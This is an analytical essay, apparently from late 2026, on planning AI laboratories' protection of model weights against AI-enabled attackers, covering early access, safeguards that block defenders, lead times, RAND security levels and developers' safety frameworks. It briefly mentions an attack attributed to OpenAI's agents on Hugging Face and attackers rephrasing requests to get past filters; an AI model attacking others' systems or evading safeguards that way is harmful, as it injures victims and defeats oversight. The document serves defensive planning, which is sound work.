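A laboratory can lengthen its interval by starting to search its own systems before it announces a model. Glasswing's launch partners had Mythos Preview for several weeks before April, and Anthropic had it for longer. The search competes with product preparation for staff and chips, and commercial pressure favours the product. Only the leading laboratory gets this advantage. OpenAI is not among Glasswing's named partners, so unless it was one of the unnamed ones, it had to defend itself in April with its own models or public ones.

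Early access helps defenders less with slow projects. Four months is long enough to scan and repair a great deal of code, but not to construct a separate building for the model weights.

### Safeguards that turn defenders away

Developers release a strong model to the public only with safeguards that block dangerous requests. In July, those safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests while it was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, so it had to finish the work with open-weight models.

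Such mistakes are hard to avoid because an investigator and an attacker may both paste in the same malicious code and ask what it does. Defenders also far outnumber attackers. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to analyse attack code and ten are attackers. A filter that stops 90 percent of attackers and wrongly stops 10 percent of defenders would turn away nine attackers and 99 defenders.

The filter also affects the two groups differently. An attacker it blocks can rephrase the request, switch to another account or use an open-weight model, usually with no deadline. An investigator blocked during a break-in loses hours with the intruder still inside. Loosening the filter for everyone is an unattractive remedy. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview.

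Trusted-access programmes vet users instead of each request. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models with some cyber safeguards turned off, for work such as searching for flaws and testing an organisation's defences. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers on similar grounds. The developer decides once, when there is no emergency, whether a user is genuine.

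Vetting for trusted access favours organisations that are large, well known and in the right country. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview under Glasswing, and Chinese and Russian companies could not join, though people elsewhere use their products. Attackers also have reason to steal trusted accounts. If each member organisation independently has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does in a given year is 39 percent with 50 members and 87 percent with 200. The developer can close a stolen account only after noticing the theft.

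A laboratory can use its own model without safeguards, but its suppliers need permission to do so. If safeguards block a supplier's requests for help on the first day of a break-in, the delay puts the laboratory's data at risk too. The laboratory can require suppliers to enrol in a trusted-access programme before an incident, and to keep a capable open-weight model ready on their own machines in case the programme fails.

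## Planning for the attacker of the completion date

Early access to a strong model helps little with slow projects, such as constructing a separate building for the model weights. A laboratory should therefore design them to withstand the attackers it expects when the work ends and while the upgrade is in use.

Applying this rule takes two estimates. The lead time, L, is the time from deciding on a security measure to having it working. The service life, S, is how long the measure must hold before something better replaces it. The laboratory will rely on the measure from month L to month L + S. Attackers' tools improve throughout, so the measure faces its strongest attackers at the end.

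Suppose a laboratory decides in December 2026 on an upgrade with a lead time of 18 months and a service life of three years. The upgrade opens in June 2028 and has to last until June 2031. If its replacement also takes 18 months, work on the replacement has to begin by December 2029. If the service life were only one year, that work would have to begin by December 2027, six months before the first upgrade opened.

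### How long upgrades take

Published lead times are scarce and imprecise. In 2024, RAND wrote that if AI systems quickly became more capable, laboratories would need, "starting today", to invest far more than they seemed likely to. It expected some SL5 measures to take years. These statements imply urgency but do not include a schedule for each level.

The best clue to how long SL3 takes is how long laboratories have taken so far. The *Financial Times* report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 came about two and a half years after RAND published its list of measures. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, in September 2023, and reported on its protections at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) 20 months later, in May 2025. ASL-3 is a company standard and is not the same as RAND's SL3. Neither figure shows how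 fast a determined laboratory could go, because Anthropic's policy called for the protections only once a model needed them.

SL4 needs buildings, specialised hardware and a large security staff, so its lead time depends partly on builders, suppliers and the job market. Any estimate of the lead time for SL5 is closer to a guess about how long research will take, because SL5 depends on the tamper-proof weight device that RAND proposed.

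The table shows what determines the pace of each kind of work. The entries are judgements based on the nature of the work, not measurements.

| Work | Level | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting stray copies of the weights | SL2 | Finding them, then a decision |
| Shortening patch deadlines | SL3 | Staff time, and automatic testing of updates |
| Replacing free access to weights with reviewed functions | SL3 | Rewriting the tools that researchers use every day |
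| Screening staff | SL3 and above | Outside checks, and replacing people who refuse or fail |
| Capping outgoing data in hardware | SL4 | Design, delivery and installation in every cluster |
| Recruiting a security team of about 100 | SL4 | A small pool of qualified people |
| Separate facilities for the weights | SL4 | Construction, power and supply-chain checks |
| A tamper-proof device for the weights | SL5 | Design problems that nobody had solved in 2024 |

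Much of this work can be done in parallel, so the longest chain of dependent tasks determines the total time. If a building takes 15 months to construct and fitting the data caps inside it takes another three, hiring analysts faster will not make the building open any sooner.

AI probably shortens software work more than it shortens anything else in the table. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using its model Claude to speed up the replacement of outside suppliers' software with its own. If AI cut a 12-month rebuild to four months, the frontier's time horizon would grow 1.8-fold during the project instead of 5.9-fold, at AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months. But few outsiders will have examined the new software, whereas thousands of organisations may already have tested the product it replaces.

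Staff vetting is harder to speed up. Gekker and colleagues treat vetting suited to sensitive AI work as something government and industry have to develop together, so a laboratory may not be able to buy good vetting. But it can start recruiting and screening staff early, because neither depends on the building's final design.

A project can finish well before its planned date, as one of Anthropic's did. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set on 19 February 2026, to find weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological and chemical misuse at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of meeting the goal by 1 January 2027, and met it on 6 October 2026, after seven and a half months instead of ten. The work was mostly software, so it is weak evidence about how long buildings take.

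Anthropic also sensibly measured its new system against outsiders' findings from April to September 2026, when the project was nearly complete, rather than against what they could do in February.

### An 18-month upgrade

The laboratory that decides in December 2026 can estimate how much attack capability will have grown by June 2028. Over a project of L months, the best closed model's cyber time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/d), where d is the doubling time in months. Open-weight models that trail by g months reach 2^((L − g)/d) times the time horizon of today's best closed model. The table uses AISI's doubling times from February 2026 and November 2025, and lags of four and seven months.

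| Model in June 2028 | Horizon doubles every 4.7 months | Horizon doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 14 times today's best | 4.8 times |
| Open-weight model, 4 months behind | 7.9 times | 3.4 times |
| Open-weight model, 7 months behind | 5.1 times | 2.6 times |

In every case, the free models of June 2028 are well ahead of the best closed model of December 2026. A laboratory that tested its finished upgrade only against the best model available when the upgrade began would be using a weaker model than those available to any criminal group with rented chips.

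To illustrate the multiples, suppose that today's best closed model has an 80 percent horizon of two hours, and that models make fatal mistakes at a steady rate. It would complete a 20-hour attack on a network with no defenders about 11 percent of the time. An open-weight model in June 2028 would complete the same attack 64 to 75 percent of the time with the faster doubling time, and 42 to 52 percent with the slower one. With either doubling time, an attack that is unlikely to succeed today would succeed about half the time or more for an ordinary criminal in June 2028.

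These figures illustrate the rule and do not forecast 2028. Nobody has measured their starting point, and newer models have already improved faster than the assumed doubling times. Progress could also slow. The lag could shrink, or it could grow if open-weight developers stopped releasing their best models. The horizon also doesn't measure how many attackers will try or whether a security team will catch them.

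Overruns matter as much as the choice of doubling time. If the project takes 24 months instead of 18, the frontier grows 34-fold instead of 14-fold with the faster doubling, and eightfold instead of 4.8-fold with the slower one. A planner who ignored the possible delay would understate growth more than twofold in the faster case.

Over the full service life, the calculation gives too wide a range to design for. By June 2031, 54 months after the decision, the frontier's horizon would have grown about 108-fold at the slower doubling rate and almost 2,900-fold at the faster one. For the later years, a planner does better to identify the measures that depend on the attacker's skill and give those a short service life. A cap built into the network hardware can reasonably stay for years, while an alert system might need replacing after one year.

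### Risk analyses with an expiry date

A threat analysis can go out of date before the upgrade based on it is finished. In December 2026, the NCSC told organisations that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, although the newest of these were only 11 months old.

An analysis that looked further ahead would also have needed review. In May 2025, the NCSC published an assessment of the threat up to 2027. A laboratory that began an 18-month upgrade based on it would have finished in November 2026, and a month later the agency's advice would have put the assessment among those to review. Some of the assessment has held up well, including its view that AI tools would widen access to intrusion capability, so a planner reviewing an older analysis has to find out which parts still hold.

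AISI had a similar experience over a much shorter period. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that Zero Energy took five months to build and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. If people whose job is to measure attack capability can misjudge it over five months, a laboratory should expect to misjudge it over 18 months.

Accepted risks need the same treatment. Organisations often record a weakness but leave it unfixed because they judge that attackers are unlikely to use it. KBY Technologies reads the NCSC's statement as a reason to reopen those decisions. In 2025, for example, a laboratory might have tolerated a week's delay in patching a research server because skilled people needed longer than that to build an exploit. Models can now build some exploits within hours, so that reason no longer holds, even if the server has not changed.

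Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after notifying the software's maker, instead of 90. The old policy assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. Anthropic wrote that neither assumption "holds today". The company could tell that its assumptions had failed because it could state what they were.

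The change also affects other laboratories' plans. Under the new policy, a serious flaw that Anthropic reports on 1 January could become public on 31 January, whether or not the maker has fixed it. Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as systems in critical infrastructure. If an upgrade relies on a supplier having three months to fix each flaw, part of its design would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

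A planner can do the same with an upgrade by writing down each assumption about the attacker next to the evidence that would overturn it. In June 2026, a planner could reasonably have written "No open-weight model can complete a long attack on an undefended network." In July, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which would have triggered a review well before the builders finished.

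The newest official assessment, the NCSC report of November 2026, covers the period to 2028, which is about when an upgrade begun now would be finished. Most of the upgrade's service life would fall outside the forecast, so the report is not enough by itself to plan the upgrade.

### What makes developers raise their protection

The leading developers have published policies that set out when a model needs more protection. A policy can tie protection to the model's capability, a named grade of attacker or a date, and these choices show whether it accounts for future attackers.

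Older versions of Anthropic's policy used thresholds for dangerous capabilities to determine when the company should upgrade its safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, describes how version 3.0 overhauled that arrangement, which had included a commitment to pause.

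The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on version 3.0, the recommendations name RAND's SL4 and call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Recommending SL4 means planning for a particular class of attacker, OC4. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic has not committed to following it unilaterally. If the *Financial Times* report is right, Anthropic's security is about one level below what it recommends.

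The Roadmap gives its goals target dates and a stated degree of confidence. In April 2026, Anthropic replaced the goal of launching ambitious "moonshot" research projects with more detailed goals for projects already under way. Detailed goals with dates suit work with a long lead time, because outsiders can see whether it is late. But as thezvi points out, Anthropic can change the goals, so they are plans and not commitments.

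Anthropic's Risk Reports, which thezvi says appear every three to six months, cover threat models as well as safeguards, so each one is a chance to revise the attacker the company assumes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, even treats model weight security as one of the barriers against the company's own models misbehaving, which few people would have expected in a 2023 security plan. But on the schedule thezvi describes, a sudden jump in attackers' abilities would not by itself bring a report forward.

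OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also starts from model capability. In its 2025 version, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. The cybersecurity definition of Critical describes what a model can do to hardened systems and doesn't include a grade of attacker or a date. The rating still gives some warning of what open-weight models may do some months later. But the ratings of OpenAI's models don't change if another company's model raises the minimum capability of attackers.

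Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to recommend security according to a model's capability. Its 2025 versions recommended security in line with SL2 for models that greatly help cyber attackers, SL3 for models that could substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Outsiders can look up what each level contains and which attacker it should stop. But the scale relies on 2024 assumptions about what each attacker can do. If a criminal group gained an OC4 team's supply of zero-days, it would defeat more of SL3 than RAND expected, and the framework would still recommend the same level.

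| Policy | What triggers more protection | How it identifies the attacker | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Capability thresholds | Through its own security standards | None for upgrades |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Capability, in recommendations to the industry | SL4 in those recommendations | Roadmap targets, which it can change |
| OpenAI (2025) | High and Critical capability ratings | Not in the ratings | None in the ratings |
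| Google DeepMind (2025) | Critical capability levels | RAND security levels | None in the levels |

Stronger attackers are not a trigger in any of these schemes, although they can prompt a company to act. The gap is widest for a model that the developer has already rated, because its capabilities stay much the same while the tools for stealing it improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a changing threat may require new safeguards even if the model does not change.

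Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 percent. Many policies use phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development, and all scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk is acceptable. The scores predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy, and they cover companies' written policies, not their practices. The researchers work for or with SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stricter risk management and whose own framework supplied the criteria. Even so, the lack of a figure for acceptable risk is a serious gap, because a planner cannot work out the required protection level without an acceptable yearly chance of theft.

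The law may make the gap harder to close. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. A company whose framework specifies a precise attacker and date would be easier to fine than one whose framework promises appropriate measures.

Companies can also act before their policies force them to. In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur reports that this moved the start of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that no incident had prompted it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with security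 progress by January. He would base that decision on the company's own progress rather than on a measured estimate of what attackers can do.

### Planning choices and their costs

A laboratory cannot do everything at once, and each way of preparing for a stronger attacker costs something different.

| Choice | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start long-lived measures first | Protection that fades slowly | Money spent long before any protection arrives |
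| Build in spare margin | Absorbs overruns and bad forecasts | Capacity that may never be needed |
| Set review dates by measured capability | Changes the design while it is still cheap to change | Constant testing, and some false alarms |
| Keep fewer copies of the weights | Helps within weeks | Less convenience, and fewer places to run the model |
| Release or train later | Gives unfinished work time to catch up | Lost lead over rivals |

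A planner can find the latest sensible start for slow work by counting back from the date the protection is needed. If it must be ready in June 2028, a building that takes 18 months has to start by December 2026, and staff screening that takes nine months has to start by September 2027. Starting slow measures first is no reason to delay quick ones. Deleting stray copies could wait until the last few weeks, but the laboratory should do it now because it takes little effort and helps at once.

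Security margin can be measured in time as well as money. A laboratory that opens in June 2028 with a year of margin is designed to withstand the attacker expected in June 2029. Some margin costs almost nothing if the laboratory includes it in the design. If a cap on outbound data allows 1 percent of the weights' size to leave each year, a thief who compresses the weights 32-fold would need about three years to take them. If the same hardware can enforce a cap of 0.1 percent, the thief would need about 31 years, though some people would have to work within the tighter limit. Adding a separate building later costs far more, because the weights, the chips and the people would all have to move again.

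**Review dates set by measured capability** work like the entries in the list of assumptions. The laboratory chooses a test, such as an open-weight model solving Zero Energy, and reviews the design as soon as that happens. It also schedules a review every six months in case no test is passed. KBY Technologies suggests measuring how long the laboratory takes to install a supplier's patch on internet-facing systems after its release. If exploits get faster and patching does not, the review is overdue.

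Attackers with open-weight models may have a new ability four to seven months after a closed model first shows it. A laboratory that waits for the closed model's result before starting an 18-month project will finish 11 to 14 months too late, or the full 18 months too late against a state with its own frontier model. Such triggers are therefore useful for adjusting a project already under way or starting measures that take a few weeks, but not for deciding when to start a building.

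Keeping fewer copies of the weights is usually the most worthwhile measure, since the benefit does not depend on a forecast. The drawbacks become serious only once the laboratory has removed the copies nobody needs, because cutting those that serve customers may slow answers and make a data centre failure more disruptive. Mathur reports that Anthropic has taken a related step by setting up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and that it plans to move more research into similar environments. Concentrating the weights makes each remaining site more valuable to a thief, so the laboratory has to spend some of what it saves on protecting those sites.

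How much a delay hurts depends on how close the competition is. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. The delay gives Anthropic six weeks in which the next model's weights do not yet exist to steal and more than 100 additional employees move to safety and security work. Over the same period, attackers' time horizon grows by 13 to 23 percent, depending on which of AISI's two doubling rates is used.

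Six weeks is enough time to fix thousands of software flaws and tighten access, but far too little for construction. A company with a lead of a few months is unlikely to wait 18 months voluntarily. A delay is most useful at the end of an upgrade project that is running late, when the new model would otherwise be placed behind unfinished protections.

Some measures are worth more to society than to the company that pays for them. Gekker and colleagues propose that governments and laboratories form partnerships to fund such measures, and that governments share classified intelligence about threats. This intelligence would improve a laboratory's plan, because laboratories know little about the states they are planning against. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked a national strategy for deterring theft by states above every technical measure. Deterrence could reduce the number of attempted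 thefts without any change to the building, but a laboratory cannot buy it.

### The cost of building too much

Security can damage research, because it rules out some useful tools and approvals take up staff time. A laboratory that builds defenses against an attacker who never comes will have slowed its work for nothing, and it may lose its lead to a less careful rival.

The objection is about costs, which can be compared with what the extra protection might save. Suppose a margin of extra security costs $50 million and matters only if a stronger attacker arrives, when it would cut the yearly chance of theft from 30 to 10 percent during a two-year service life. Suppose also that a theft would cost the laboratory $1 billion. If the stronger attacker arrives, the margin lowers the chance of at least one theft over the two years from 51 to 19 percent, which saves an expected $320 million. The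 margin is therefore worth buying if the chance of that attacker arriving is above about 16 percent.

The answer changes if the restrictions also slow research by an amount worth $100 million a year, because the total cost is then $250 million and the chance has to be above 78 percent. In this example the slowdown matters much more than the construction bill, so the objection is strong against measures that hinder every researcher daily and weak against those that mostly cost money. Including the harm a theft would do to people outside the company would lower both thresholds.

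A laboratory can avoid part of the slowdown by building the isolated rooms, installing data caps with loose settings and finishing staff screening in advance, then tightening the rules only when a measured trigger shows that the stronger attacker is close. Tightening them would take days because the work with a long lead time would already be complete. In the example, the laboratory would pay the $200 million slowdown only if the attacker arrived, so the extra security would be worth buying if the chance of that arrival were above 42 percent instead of 78 percent.

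This approach works only if the laboratory recognizes the threat in time and managers then tighten the rules as promised. A state could attack years before any public benchmark revealed its abilities. Managers would also have to decide whether to tighten the rules at the worst time, with a new model nearly ready. A laboratory that expects states to be interested in its newest and most capable weights has good reason to apply the restrictions to them from the start, while letting most researchers work on less dangerous models under looser rules.

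### Planning on weak forecasts

Forecasts of attack capability, including AISI's, have a poor record. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress in general could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically by 2030. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed. A building designed around the wrong threat is a good example of the first danger.

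A laboratory that designs for today's attacker is also relying on a forecast, that attack capability will stay the same for 18 months and then for the whole service life. That forecast has the least evidence of those available. Even if frontier progress stopped, open-weight models would probably keep catching up for a while, so the minimum capability of attackers would keep rising.

The laboratory also does not need to know the doubling time for most decisions. It can test each choice at both the faster and the slower rate to see whether the answer changes. Patching within hours makes sense at either rate, because exploits already take only hours. So does removing stray copies. Putting the data cap in hardware instead of software makes sense as long as intruders are likely to gain administrator accounts, and the Zero Energy results indicate that this is already likely enough. The number of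 analysts to hire, the number of software layers and the service life of an alert system depend on the rate, but the laboratory can settle those later in the project.

Weak forecasts do limit planning when a decision depends on how fast attackers improve and cannot wait. The clearest case is the choice between an SL4 facility now and a much more expensive design closer to SL5. That choice depends on how quickly the strongest states improve and how much they want the weights, and there is little public evidence about either. A laboratory can make a mistake easier to correct by reserving land, power and network routes for the stronger design while building the weaker one. It should also record why it stopped at SL4, so that later reviewers can check whether the reason still holds.
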